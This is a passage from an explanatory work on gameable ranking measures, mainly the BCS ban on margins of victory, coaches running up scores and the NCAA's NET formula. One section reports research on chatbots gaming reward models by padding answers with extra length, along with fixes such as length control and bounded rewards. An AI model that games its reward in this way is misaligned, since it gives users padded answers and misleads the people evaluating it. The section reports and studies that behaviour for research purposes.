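In the spring of 2001 the BCS coordinator, John Swofford, said that margins of victory should not play a significant role. The Los Angeles Times' *If You're Keeping Score at Home, You Must Be Tired* reported that the organizers told the analysts to remove or greatly reduce them, or risk expulsion. The New York Times and Dunkel would not adjust their rankings and left. The Colley Matrix and a ranking by Peter Wolfe, a physician, replaced theirs. Richard Billingsley took margins out of his formula, and Kenneth Massey wrote a new version without them for the BCS. By Palm's account, four of the eight computer rankings still used margins after these changes.

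That season Miami finished first, unbeaten. Nebraska came second, although its one loss, 62–36 to Colorado, had kept it out of its conference's championship game. Colorado, with two losses, came third, 0.05 points behind Nebraska. Oregon had one loss and was second in both polls, but it came fourth.

The two groups of computers disagreed sharply about Oregon. Rosenblatt (2002), in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula*, reported these ranks:

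| Computer rankings | Oregon's ranks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four without margins | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 |
| Four with margins | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7.00 |

The formula that year dropped each team's best and worst computer ranks, which left Oregon with 3, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 4.83. Dropping the best and worst of the four rankings that ignored margins would have left two third places, an average of 3. Including margins worsened Oregon's score by about 1.8 points, nearly twice the penalty for losing a game. Colorado also overtook Oregon because of a quality-win bonus of 2.3 points, but that bonus doesn't explain how Nebraska finished ahead of Oregon.

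One reading of these numbers is that counting margins penalized Oregon for winning close games. In a student newspaper column, *BCS scoring methods should be exchanged for playoff system*, Quinonez (2002) counted five Oregon wins by seven points or fewer and took them as proof that scores don't always show how good a team is. The bowl results seemed to support this view. Oregon easily beat Colorado, which had routed Nebraska, while Nebraska trailed Miami 34–0 at halftime of the title game and lost 37–14.

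A forecaster would be less impressed by the five close wins. In the model described earlier, a team 4 points better than its opponent wins about 60 percent of the time, so it would win five such games in a row only about one time in 13. A team that has done so has probably been lucky as well as good. The computer rankings that used margins rated Oregon lower for roughly this reason. The bowl results are evidence against those rankings, but two games can't outweigh evidence from dozens of seasons.

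The opposite reading is that ignoring margins hides how badly Nebraska lost, because a formula that leaves out the score treats 62–36 the same as a one-point defeat. Voters saw the score, and Quinonez thought it was a main reason they rated Oregon so highly afterwards. Quinonez disliked margins as a measure but argued that computers should be free to use them as long as voters did. People who wanted Oregon in the title game often relied on the size of Nebraska's loss while asking the computers to ignore the size of Oregon's wins.

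Using margins didn't stop Nebraska from finishing second, though, which Palm credits to its strong computer rankings. A rating that averages margins gives every game equal weight, including a rout. Nebraska had played 12 games, so losing to Colorado by 1 point instead of 26 would have raised its average margin by only about 2 points. It could make up that much with heavy wins over weak opponents, such as its 51–7 win over Kansas. The voters gave the Colorado game far more weight. That is reasonable if no number of easy wins should make up for a 26-point loss, but a simple average doesn't include that judgement about merit.

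### The 2002 ban and its two motives

In June 2002 the new coordinator, Mike Tranghese, e-mailed the eight analysts to say they could stay only if they stopped using margins, according to The Vindicator's *Victory margin is target of BCS*. Herman Matthews and David Rothman refused and left. Matthews produced a ranking for the Scripps Howard News Service, and Rothman was a retired statistician who had published ratings since 1963, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2001 profile of the analysts, *Now Seen ... but Not Nerd*. Wolfe removed margins, and Sagarin created the separate ranking already described. The New York Times returned after a consultant took margins out of its old formula, which brought the number of computer rankings to seven.

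Matthews also recalculated his final 2001 ratings without margins. Tennessee, which had just beaten Michigan by 28 points in a bowl game, fell from second to third, and Michigan rose from 20th to 18th. These changes are small but in the expected direction, since a rout counts the same as a narrow win when margins are ignored.

The official reason for the ban was sportsmanship. Rosenblatt reported for the Associated Press that the organizers wanted to stop teams from running up the score to improve their position in the standings. Tranghese said that neither the coaches nor the athletic directors wanted margins in the formula. Palm says instead that the goal was to avoid a repeat of Oregon's case. According to Roanoke College's *Ratings Final 01*, a commentary from just after the season, everyone was proposing changes that would have made Oregon Miami's opponent. The new formula did put Oregon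 second when applied to 2001. But the organizers had also reduced the quality-win bonus, so this doesn't show that removing margins alone was enough.

The two aims called for different remedies. All four computer rankings that still used margins already gave less credit for each additional point, and Wolfe's gave none beyond 21, so a coach leading by 21 gained nothing in that ranking by scoring again. Tighter limits of this kind could have discouraged blowouts while keeping some of the information in the scores. They would have helped Oregon much less, because its wins were too narrow, and only a complete ban on margins makes a 3-point win count as much as a 21-point win.

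So the ban's completeness and timing both fit an attempt to fix what happened to Oregon better than they fit the official aim. The concern about sportsmanship was still genuine, since Swofford had pressed the analysts to reduce the role of margins months before anyone knew how Oregon's season would end. A ban is also easier to explain to the public than a limit, though not necessarily easier to enforce. CBS Sports later questioned whether Sagarin's BCS ranking had ever ignored scores, as Sagarin said it had.

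### What voters gave for a large win

The ban applied only to the computers. Voters could still reward a team for winning 50–0, and coaches believed they did. Logan tested this belief along with the others in the study of AP voters, using data on 25 prominent teams and more than 6,000 games from 1980 to 2004. Logan compared each ranked team's poll points before and after a game, and estimated how the change depended on the result, the opponent, and where and when in the season the game was played.

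The average poll had 65 voters, so a gain of 65 points is equivalent to every voter moving a team up one place. The table gives the effect of a very large or very small margin, beyond the effect of winning or losing. The second column of figures allows for the possibility that voters favour a particular team throughout a season.

| Result | Extra AP points | Extra AP points, allowing for team and season |
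|---|---|---|
| Win by more than 17 | +8.8 | +26.4 |
| Win by 3 or fewer | −8.4 | −12.2 |
| Loss by 3 or fewer | +29.6 | +29.6 |
| Loss by more than 17 | −46.9 | −53.3 |

(Logan's text defines a blowout as a margin above 17, though the notes to the main results give 14.)

In the first column, the reward for a large win is equivalent to about one voter in seven moving the team up one place, which is not statistically significant. In the second, it is about two voters in five, which is significant. In both, the penalty for a heavy defeat is larger than the reward for a large win. The estimates for narrow wins are small and could easily be chance. On average, voters punished heavy defeats, gave little credit for large wins and mostly didn't mark teams down for close ones. They treated the contenders of 2001 the same way, ranking Nebraska fourth after it lost by 26 points and Oregon second despite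 all its close games.

Logan calls the benefit of a large win negligible, and for most teams in most weeks it was, since winning mattered far more than the margin. But the margin could matter in a near tie. Under the formula used in 2004, 26 AP points were worth roughly the gap between LSU and USC in the rerun of 2003. A team that won several games by wide margins might have gained more in total, but the study measured week-to-week changes and did not track gains over a season.

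There are other reasons to be cautious about the small estimate. A team that already tops every ballot can't gain points, whatever the score. Voters may also have expected a strong team to crush a weak one and ranked it accordingly before the game, in which case it needed the large win just to keep its place. A coach deciding whether to score again cares about what happens if the team falls short of those expectations, and a comparison of average wins may not capture that.

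The study also doesn't cover the coaches' poll, whose ballots were secret until the end of the 2005 regular season. Coaches spend most of the week preparing for their next opponent, so they may rely on final scores more than sportswriters do. Logan's averages also can't show whether voters behaved differently after the ban, because 22 of the 25 seasons came before it.

Coaches acted on what they believed voters wanted. Logan traces that belief to memorable cases such as Penn State's 1994 game against Indiana. Penn State had built a comfortable lead, but Indiana scored late to make the final score 35–29, and voters dropped Penn State from first to second, behind Nebraska. A coach who remembers that game will want more points in the fourth quarter, even if the average voter over 25 years hardly noticed margins.

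### Running up the score after the ban

The 2001 season had already suggested that a partial ban might do little to discourage lopsided scores. Half the computer rankings at the time ignored margins and the others limited them, yet on one Saturday that November the five leading contenders outscored their opponents by a combined 267–30. Florida beat Vanderbilt 71–13. Miami beat Temple 38–0, but its lead over Nebraska in the coaches' poll still shrank from 32 points to 23 after Nebraska won by 44.

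These scores don't show that every coach was playing for votes. A large difference in talent or ordinary caution can produce the same final score. Florida had taken out its starting quarterback at 44–0, and his talented replacement kept scoring. On the same day, Washington led Stanford by only seven when it scored on fourth down with four seconds left to win 42–28. If its quarterback had knelt with the ball instead, Stanford would have taken possession with a few seconds to play.

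After the complete ban, coaches said that margins still mattered to them. Logan cites New York Times interviews from October 2002, the first season under the new rule, in which coaches admitted that they had to think about margins to impress voters. A 2007 Associated Press report found coaches who still thought so. The ban had removed margins from only one part of the formula, and the 2004 revision increased the weight of the polls, where coaches believed margins counted, to two thirds of the standings.

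The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* cites two well-known examples from the 2008 season, taken from the ESPN columnist Pat Forde. Oklahoma scored 45 points in the fourth quarters of two consecutive late-season games, 31 of them in the second half of the quarter. In one of those games, its quarterback was still throwing towards the end zone with a 34-point lead and less than four minutes left. Florida, leading Miami 23–3, kicked a field goal with 25 seconds left. It then gained points in both polls, but the field goal may not have been the reason, since teams usually gain points when they win. The two teams later played each other for the title.

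Such examples prove that teams still ran up the score after the ban, but not whether they did it less often. No one appears to have published a study comparing blowouts before and after the ban. A good test would measure how often teams kept their starters in, or kept passing, late in games they already led by three touchdowns. It would compare title contenders with teams that had no chance of a high ranking, before and after 2002. Simply counting lopsided games wouldn't be enough, because scoring can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the BCS. If the ban worked, the contenders should have eased off more than the other teams.

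## How much weight to give a measure that can be gamed

The BCS organizers could have counted margins of victory in full, given them less weight, capped them or removed them. Between 2000 and 2002 they went from counting margins in full to removing them. A *cap* is a limit above which a higher measurement earns no more credit. These options overlap, because a cap of one point reduces every margin to a win or loss, which is all the computer rankings could use after the organizers banned margins.

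Lenders face the same choice with credit scores, and search engines with the text of websites, because borrowers and site owners can change the data the formulas use.

### Why the best weight is lower than the one that fits the data

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) concluded in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a designer who can commit to a rule in advance should use data that can be gamed, but give it less weight than a statistical fit would.

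A football version shows why. Suppose each team has a quality q and a gaming ability g. The two are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across teams. The margin the ranking sees is

margin = q + w × g

where w is the weight the ranking gives to margins. A coach with a high g is good at running up the score or doesn't mind doing it, but even that coach does it more when margins count for more. (What gaming adds to the margin is therefore w × g, not g alone.) The ranking estimates a team's quality as w times its margin, and the expected squared error is

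error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part is the loss from giving real differences in quality less than full credit. The second is the loss from gaming, which grows quickly with w because a higher weight makes teams game more and also counts more of what that gaming adds to the measure.

| Weight on margins | How a designer might arrive at it | Error | Weight a new fit would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
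| 0 | Ignoring margins | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Committing to the best weight | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | Refitting until the weight settles | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | Fitting to data from before margins counted | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows the result for a naive designer, who fits the ranking to past seasons when margins didn't count. Nobody padded margins in those seasons, so they matched team quality exactly, and the fit gives them full weight. Once the new ranking takes effect, teams pad their margins, and the error is as large as if the ranking had ignored margins.

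The designer can collect new data and refit the weight. After a season at weight w, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + w²), so the designer would go from 1 to 0.50, then to 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. But the error would be lower at 0.59. Moving there from 0.68 adds 0.03 to the error because the ranking no longer makes full use of the margins, but it removes 0.06 because teams game less and the margins become more informative.

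The difference can reverse a ranking. For example, one team might have a quality of 1 and no gaming ability, while another has a quality of 0.35 and a gaming ability of 1. The stronger team's margin is 1 at either weight. The weaker team ranks first at a weight of 0.68, where its margin is 1.03, but second at 0.59, where its margin is 0.94.

The better weight is hard to stick to. After a season at 0.59, an analyst will correctly report that a weight of 0.74 would have made better use of that season's margins, but adopting it would bring the gaming back. The BCS organizers kept rewriting their formula after disputed seasons, so they were badly placed to resist such advice. Poll voters are in an even weaker position. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to use test scores as fully as the data justify, because no single college can do much to change how students prepare. The same should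 hold for 65 sportswriters, because none of them alone can make coaches ease off by ignoring a blowout.

The recommended discount is fairly small. As long as quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at least 79 percent of the one that refitting settles on. For example, if gaming ability varies twice as much as quality, refitting settles on a weight of 0.50, and the best weight is 0.42. The best weight is never zero in this model, so on accuracy alone, the model supports counting margins for less rather than banning them.

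The error also depends on which teams do the gaming. If every coach padded margins by the same amount, the order of the teams wouldn't change, so the error comes entirely from differences in how much they pad. In football the strongest teams are probably also the best at padding margins. With a correlation of 0.5 between quality and gaming ability, the best weight hardly changes (0.61), but the error falls by half, to 0.15, because gaming then mostly exaggerates real differences. With a correlation of −0.5, where weaker teams tend to game more, the error rises to 0.43.

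### When removal is justified

The designer in the model cares only about accuracy. But a blowout may be harmful in itself, because it humiliates the losers, keeps starters on the field when they could get hurt, and leaves the reserves on the bench. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who wants less manipulation for its own sake should lower the weight further.

How much further the weight should drop depends on how the harm grows with it. Suppose the harm from blowouts is proportional to the weight w on margins and equals h at full weight, measured in the same units as the error. The total loss is then (1 − w)² + w⁴ + h × w. If h is 1, the best weight drops from 0.59 to 0.39. Zero becomes best only when h reaches 2, which means that blowouts at full weight would be twice as bad as knowing nothing about the teams.

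But the harm may not shrink in proportion to the weight. If coaches run up the score as soon as margins count for anything, a small weight does as much damage as a large one. Removing margins is then better once the harm exceeds 0.71, the most that including them can reduce the error in this model. In practice, less harm was enough to justify removal, because the BCS rankings could still use wins and losses without the scores.

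Another objection to using margins concerns close games. The analyst McCracken, writing on the day of the January 2009 title game, accepted that margins improve estimates of team quality but supported the BCS ban because teams ought to play to win. That season Utah beat Texas Christian 13–10 at home, and Boise State lost to Texas Christian 17–16 on a neutral field. Most margin-based ratings would treat those results as nearly equal, which is sensible for forecasting. But if the ratings also decide who gets into the big bowls, a coach in a close game has to think about the margin as well as winning. McCracken considered giving close wins a large bonus over close losses, but thought the result would differ little from a rating without margins.

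Other things the model leaves out could lower or raise the best weight. Football scores reflect luck as well as gaming. If luck varies as much as quality, the refitted weight falls to 0.45 and the best weight to 0.42, so most of the reduction comes from ordinary statistical caution and the extra discount for gaming is slight. Some of what looks like gaming may also be worth rewarding. A team that keeps scoring with its reserves has a deep squad, and a designer might want to count that. In Frankel and Kartik's extension, with the same numbers as above, a designer whose target is more than 38 percent gaming ability should give the data more weight than the refitted amount.

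### Caps and diminishing credit

The theorem covers only rules that give every point of margin the same weight, so it doesn't apply to caps. Caps are attractive because they can weight the points that decide a game differently from points scored after it is decided.

The table compares full credit, a cap at 21 points, and a diminishing scale on which each point earns less than the one before it until credit stops at 21. (For a margin m of up to 21, the scale gives 2m − m²/21.)

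| Margin | Full credit | Cap at 21 | Diminishing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 11.7 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 18.7 |
| 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 35 | 35 | 21 | 21 |

A team that leads by 14 and scores another touchdown (7 points with the usual extra kick) gains 7 points of credit under the cap but only 2.3 on the diminishing scale. A team that finishes ahead by 21 would have gained nothing from another touchdown under either rule. The cap preserves the full incentive to keep scoring until the limit, while diminishing credit weakens it gradually.

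Neither the cap nor the diminishing scale entirely removes the incentive to keep scoring with a 21-point lead, because the game continues after a team reaches the limit. Suppose a team leads by 21 and its opponent has a 30 percent chance of scoring the last touchdown. That touchdown would reduce the leader's credit under the cap by 7 points. Scoring first would prevent that loss, and this protection is worth an average of 2.1 points under the cap and 0.7 on the diminishing scale. A coach who keeps the starters in with a 21-point lead may therefore be responding sensibly to the cap.

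Caps also reduce the penalty for a heavy defeat. With a limit of 21 points, Nebraska's 26-point loss to Colorado in 2001 and its 44-point win over Kansas would each have counted as 21 and cancelled each other out.

Even with a cap, margins have a lot of influence on a ranking. McCracken ranked the 2008 teams twice, once without margins and once with diminishing credit that effectively stopped at 21 points. Unbeaten Utah came first without margins and tenth with them, one place behind Alabama, which it had just beaten in a bowl game. Utah had won five games by a touchdown or less, three of them against mediocre teams. The cap didn't prevent the drop because it only limits credit for large wins, and Utah had few of them.

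Feldman warns that a cap set too low throws away useful information, while one set too high adds little accuracy and encourages bad sportsmanship. The right number may vary from sport to sport, so Feldman wants organizers to test and review it. The NCAA ran such a test when it built a new basketball ranking.

### The NCAA caps margins in basketball, then drops the cap

On 22 August 2018 the NCAA announced the NCAA Evaluation Tool, or NET, to help a committee choose and seed the teams for the men's national tournament, starting with the 2018–19 season (Associated Press, 2018). The NET replaced the Rating Percentage Index, which had used only the winning percentages of a team, its opponents and their opponents.

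The NET had five components, one of which was scoring margin, capped at 10 points. The cap was meant to stop teams from running up the score, according to Dayton Daily News' *College Basketball*. The NCAA chose the number by running the model, with Google's help, on thousands of past games with caps from 1 to 30 points, according to CBS Sports' *The NCAA ending the RPI in favor of the 'NET'*. Dan Gavitt, who oversaw men's basketball at the NCAA, said that 10 gave the most accuracy "without going so far that we started to influence behavior of coaches", and that higher caps hardly improved accuracy. The NET also counted any overtime win as a one-point win, since the teams had been tied after 40 minutes.

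Ten points is a tight limit, since by Feldman's figures the average margin in men's college basketball is now between 12 and 16 points. The test could measure accuracy well, but it could show little about how coaches would respond to a rule that counted margins. The past games were played under an index that ignored margins, so the NCAA, like the naive designer in the model, was fitting a rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game it.

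The larger problem was another component of the NET, *net efficiency*, which had no cap. It is the number of points a team scores per 100 possessions minus the number it allows. Because the two teams in a game have nearly the same number of possessions, this is the margin of victory per 100 possessions. If each side has 70 possessions, a 21-point win is an efficiency margin of 30.

Coaches noticed within months. Sports Illustrated's *How Efficiency Margin Is Impacting Team Résumés Under the NCAA's NET Rankings* (2019) reported that LSU's coach, Will Wade, thanked Alabama for dribbling out the last possession of a game LSU was already winning by nine. Wade said that efficiency was "why we want to pour it on". The measure didn't adjust for opponent strength at the time, so teams could easily improve their ratings by beating weak opponents by wide margins. North Carolina State, which had opened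 its season with five blowouts of teams ranked below 300th, stood 26th in the NET but would have been 112th in the old index. That doesn't prove that the university scheduled those games with the NET in mind, since the ranking was new when it played them.

On 11 May 2020 the NCAA cut the NET formula from five components to two for the 2020–21 season, according to the Associated Press (2020). It kept a results-based index that rewards wins over good teams, and net efficiency, which it now adjusted for opponent and location. It dropped winning percentage, the location-weighted version of winning percentage, and the capped margin. CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings used to build the March Madness* pointed out that efficiency had been an uncapped margin all along and now had the most weight in the formula.

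Adjusting for opponents solved part of the problem. A 40-point win over a very weak team counts for less if the formula predicted it. But once a game starts, the opponent is fixed, and every further basket still raises the winner's efficiency.

The NCAA disputes that this matters. In *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?*, an explainer on the NCAA's site, McGuire (2025) calls it a misconception that teams can climb by running up the score. McGuire says that scoring margin is not a factor and that teams aim for efficient play anyway. The first claim is true only in the sense that the formula divides by possessions. The second is fair for most of a game, but a team that is 25 points ahead with two minutes left would normally slow down and send in its reserves.

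A better defence is that the gain is tiny, as On3's *How the NCAA's analytic formulas allow college basketball teams to game* argues. One extra basket in a season of 32 games with 70 possessions each raises a team's efficiency by about 0.09 points per 100 possessions. But four extra points in each of 20 games would raise it by about 3.6. On3 also reports that some coaches are now reluctant to give their least-used players the customary last minute and a half of an easy win.

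The women's tournament has used its own version of the NET since 2020–21, and The Next (2025) collected examples of lopsided games and the rankings that followed. Colorado rose from 65th to 57th the day after beating Arizona State by 35 points. Seton Hall fell from 57th to 71st after losing by 60 at Connecticut. Its coach had rested players because of a flu outbreak and an upcoming game. Harvard beat three opponents by more than 50 points each and ranked 37th, the highest in its conference, although it finished third and lost both games against second-placed Princeton. A single day's movement also depends on who won and what other teams did, so these cases don't isolate the effect of margin. Harvard's is the strongest evidence because it covers a whole season.

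Most of the coaches who spoke to The Next said they knew about the incentive but usually resisted it, mainly to avoid tiring or injuring their best players. Baylor's coach, Nicki Collen, sat her starters for nearly all of the fourth quarter at Colorado and watched a 38-point lead shrink to 22. Columbia's coach, Megan Griffith, doubted that any coach with a place in the tournament at stake ignores the ranking. There is no count of how often coaches acted on the incentive, but the case does show that capping one term does little when another term carries the same information uncapped. The BCS had a similar gap after 2002, when the computer rankings excluded margins but voters could still see them.

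### Measures that only improvement can raise

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. In the basic version, a designer publishes a rule for sorting people, such as one for granting loans, and those people then spend effort or money changing their data to get a better result. The designer has to choose a rule that will still work after these changes.

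Later work separates changes that only affect the score from changes that improve the person. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) models people who divide their effort among several activities. A student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating, and a scoring rule encourages studying only if it raises the score at least as much as cheating does for the same effort. Measures that people can raise only by getting better therefore deserve more weight. Frankel and Kartik reach a similar conclusion when the goal is accuracy. They suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to the share of available credit in use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

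Adding a second measure of quality to the football model shows the shift. Nobody can game this measure, but it contains luck with a variance of 1. Repeated refitting gives the gameable margin a weight of 0.59 and the second measure 0.21. The best committed weights are 0.50 and 0.25, and they reduce the error from 0.21 to 0.19. Being hard to game doesn't make a measure good if it is mostly noise. The margin keeps the larger weight here because gaming at that level distorts it less than luck distorts the second measure.

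In sport, the closest thing to such a measure is beating a good opponent away from home. The original NET counted a road win as 1.4 wins and a home win as 0.6, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). That component ignored the opponent's quality, so a road win over a terrible team also counted as 1.4. The later results-based index considers both opponent and location, but teams can still choose whom they play. In On3's *Clemson coach Brad Brownell frustrated Big 12 was able to 'manipulate' NET*, Brownell complained that the Big 12 had raised its efficiency by beating teams ranked around 300th by 40 and 50 points.

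### Length and bounded rewards in AI training

Answer length in AI training is much like the margin in football. Developers often train a chatbot using a *reward model*, a second AI system that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward function. Longer answers are often more complete, so people tend to prefer them, and the reward model learns to favour length. The chatbot can then raise its score by writing more, even when the extra text doesn't help.

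Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of this training's benefit came from length. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers on length alone, training still produced most of the improvement over the original chatbot. That improvement may have been measured by AI judges that favor long answers, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the training.

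One response is to correct for length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that reports how often an AI judge prefers a system's answers to those of a baseline system. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices with separate terms for the system, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length. It then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the system would win if both answers were equally long. Before the correction, the baseline system's win rate ranged from 23 to 64 percent depending on whether it was told to be brief or wordy. Afterwards the range was 42 to 52 percent. The correlation with a ranking based on people's votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction removed one gameable part of the score and left the judge's other preferences in place.

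The counterpart of a cap is a bounded reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming a reward model's score before training on it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.) They argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own method takes the difference d between an answer's score and that of a reference answer, and rewards the chatbot with

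reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Raising an answer's score from level with the reference to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward. Raising it from 4 points above to 6 adds only 0.016, so a model gains little by pushing the score to extremes, where reward models are least reliable. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, the method had an AlpacaEval win rate at least 5 percentage points higher than competing methods, and it resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data.

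The bound doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes in scoring ordinary answers. The curve is steepest near the reference answer, and if the reward model scores a padded answer above a better short one there, training will still encourage padding.

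## How the ranked teams shaped their own rank through schedules and votes

Teams could also influence their place in the BCS standings in two ways that were less visible than running up the score. Each university chose some of its own opponents, and about half of the top division's head coaches voted in one of the polls.

### The price of a hard game

A team's conference sets most of its schedule, and the university arranges the rest. In the major conferences, universities arranged three to five games a season, according to Playoff Solution (2010), a blog that argued for a playoff. An athletic director who cared only about the standings would weigh the risk of losing to a strong opponent against the credit for playing one.

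The 2003 formula, which ranked the team with the lowest total first, measured both in points. Oklahoma's defeat that December added about 3 points to its total, so this example counts a loss as 3 points. Suppose a contender can play either a weak team, which it would beat 98 percent of the time, or the fifth-ranked team, which it would beat 70 percent of the time. The 98 percent figure is realistic, since above-average top-division teams won 97.9 percent of their games against lower-division opponents in BCF Toys' *FBS vs FCS Games* (2025). Suppose also that playing the stronger team improves the contender's schedule ranking by ten places.

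| Expected effect on the contender's total | Weak opponent | Fifth-ranked opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a loss (3 points) | +0.06 | +0.90 |
| Bonus for a win (0.6 points) | 0 | −0.42 |
| Schedule ten places harder | 0 | −0.40 |
| Net | +0.06 | +0.08 |

With the bonus and the schedule term, the hard game was almost an even bet. A 2001 student newspaper article, The Daily Cardinal's *Nonconference critical to national title aspirations*, warned that contenders could no longer take chances on soft opponents. Without those two terms, the hard game is 15 times as damaging as the easy one. The organizers removed both terms for the 2004 season.

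After that, any reward for a hard game had to come from the computer rankings or the voters. In *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom*, the working-paper version of the study of AP voters, Logan (2007) concluded that teams might do better to avoid strong opponents. Voters gave no extra credit for beating a strong team, though they penalized a loss to a strong team less than a loss to a weak one. To offset the greater risk of losing to the strong team in this example, they would have had to penalize that loss only one fifteenth as much as a loss to the weak team.

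The choice is starker for a team that can reach the title game only by winning every game. Playing the stronger opponent cuts its chance of an unbeaten season by two sevenths, so the harder schedule is worthwhile only if it makes the team at least 1.4 times as likely to reach the title game when unbeaten. That increase is impossible if an unbeaten team with a soft schedule already has a better than 71 percent chance, because the new chance would have to exceed 100 percent. Most unbeaten major-conference teams probably had chances that high, though Auburn was left out in 2004 after a weak non-conference schedule.

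Teams from smaller conferences, by contrast, needed strong opponents, because they could win every game and still finish far from the top two. Strong teams had little to gain by agreeing to play them. Playoff Solution mentions that Boise State had trouble finding major-conference teams to play in 2011.

Universities couldn't precisely control how strong their schedules would be, because they agree on many games years in advance, before anyone knows who will be on either team. Logan points out that a university might plan a weak schedule and end up with a strong one. Lower-division teams were among the few opponents that an athletic director could count on to be weak.

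### Did the BCS make schedules softer?

The tier just below the top division is now called the Football Championship Subdivision, or FCS. The fan site Fear the FCS has counted the games between the two tiers for every season since 1978.

| Seasons | Usual regular season | Average number of games against lower-division teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997, before the BCS | 11 games | 42 |
| 1998–2001 | 11 games | 53 |
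| 2002–2003 | 12 games | 68 |
| 2004–2005 | 11 games | 55 |
| 2006–2013 | 12 games | 93 |
| 2014–2019, after the BCS | 12 games | 108 |

Games against lower-division teams became more common as soon as the BCS began, as its critics would expect. But the number fell from 71 to 56 when the season went back to 11 games in 2004, and rose from 54 to 78 when the twelfth game returned in 2006. The length of the season can explain both changes, but the BCS can't, because it was in place throughout. The growth also continued after the BCS ended. Fear the FCS's *2026 FCS Versus FBS Matchups* (2026) lists 126 such games in 2025 and 127 scheduled for 2026. The top division has more teams now, but that accounts for only part of the increase, because the number of these games per top-division team also rose, from about 0.5 in 2004 to 0.9 in 2024.

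The year before the BCS, 1997, is also a misleading starting point because it had the fewest games of any season counted, 35 compared with 99 in 1982.

Universities had good reasons unrelated to rank to book these games. McGee (2022), in *Will college football realignment be the end of FCS vs. FBS?*, reported that Georgia paid Samford $500,000 to visit, about the average for that season's lower-division visitors. Three major teams paid smaller top-division opponents an average of $1.4 million each, and all three lost. Lower-division teams often don't ask for a return visit, so the host keeps the income from a home game every time. An NCAA rule also lets a team count one win over a lower-division opponent towards the six it needs to play in a bowl.

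The number of non-conference games between major-conference teams rose from 83 in 1997 to 90 in 2009, according to the University of Arkansas. Steve Dittmore and two students at the university had expected a decline. The season had grown by a game, so these matchups probably still made up a smaller share of non-conference games. Dittmore suspects that teams picked only major opponents they could beat, but the count can't show that.

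Playoff Solution's figures provide a rough test of whether the formula's schedule term encouraged teams to play stronger opponents. The six major conferences played an average of 39 percent of their non-conference games against major opponents from 1998 to 2003, while the term was in force, and 35 percent from 2004 to 2009. The drop is consistent with the term having had an effect, but it is small and uneven. The Southeastern Conference's share rose, the Pac-10's barely changed, and the Atlantic Coast Conference's fell partly because Miami and Virginia Tech joined, which turned some of its non-conference games into conference games. Many of the games from 2004 onwards had also been arranged under the old formula.

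The extra game and the money therefore explain more of the change than the BCS does. If rank mattered much, title contenders should have softened their schedules more than teams with no hope of a title, but no one seems to have compared the two groups. Texas and USC are prominent exceptions to the change. According to BCF Toys, neither played a lower-division team from 2007 to 2024.

### California, Texas and the last ballots of 2004

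In 2004 a major-conference team that finished in the top four was guaranteed a BCS game, even if it hadn't won its conference. USC, Oklahoma and Auburn held the top three places, and unbeaten Utah was set to take the only other open spot. That left California and Texas competing for fourth place, which was worth $4.5 million to the winner's conference. The loser would miss the BCS games.

California led Texas by 0.0013 going into the last weekend. Texas had already finished its regular season, and its coach, Mack Brown, publicly asked voters in both polls to move the team up, the Sun Journal reported. California still had to play at Southern Mississippi. It won 26–16 and, according to The New York Sun's *Surprises Emerge In Final BCS Poll*, knelt with the ball in the final seconds instead of trying to score again. California then lost ground to Texas in both polls.

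The Los Angeles Times article *Cal Has a Gripe the Size of Texas* (2004) identified nine AP voters, out of 65, who had moved Texas above California. Three of the nine were from Texas newspapers. John Rohde of the Daily Oklahoman thought California should have "drilled" its opponent. Neal McCready of the Mobile Register kept California in fourth place but raised Texas from ninth to fifth. Angry Texas fans had sent him over 1,100 e-mails, but he said he made the change because he had studied the teams more closely.

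The coaches' votes were harder to explain. No coach had ranked California below sixth the week before, but now four ranked it seventh and two eighth. None of the AP voters, whose ballots were public, ranked it below sixth, according to the Associated Press (2004). California's coach and the commissioner of its conference asked to see the coaches' ballots. The coaches had voted 32–29 earlier that year to keep them secret, and their association refused to release them, so outsiders couldn't check whether the six low votes came from coaches with something to gain.

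Texas finished 0.0129 ahead of California in the National Football Foundation's final standings, after trailing by 0.0013 a week earlier. During that week, California's lead over Texas shrank by 43 points in the coaches' poll and by 23 in the AP poll. Under the formula, those changes were worth 0.0094 and 0.0047, which together account for almost all of the 0.0142 swing. Either change alone would have put Texas ahead.

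Timing may have mattered as much as interest. A hurricane had forced California to move the Southern Mississippi game from September to December. Palm has no doubt that the same 10-point win in September would have left California in fourth place.

### The Associated Press leaves and the Harris poll arrives

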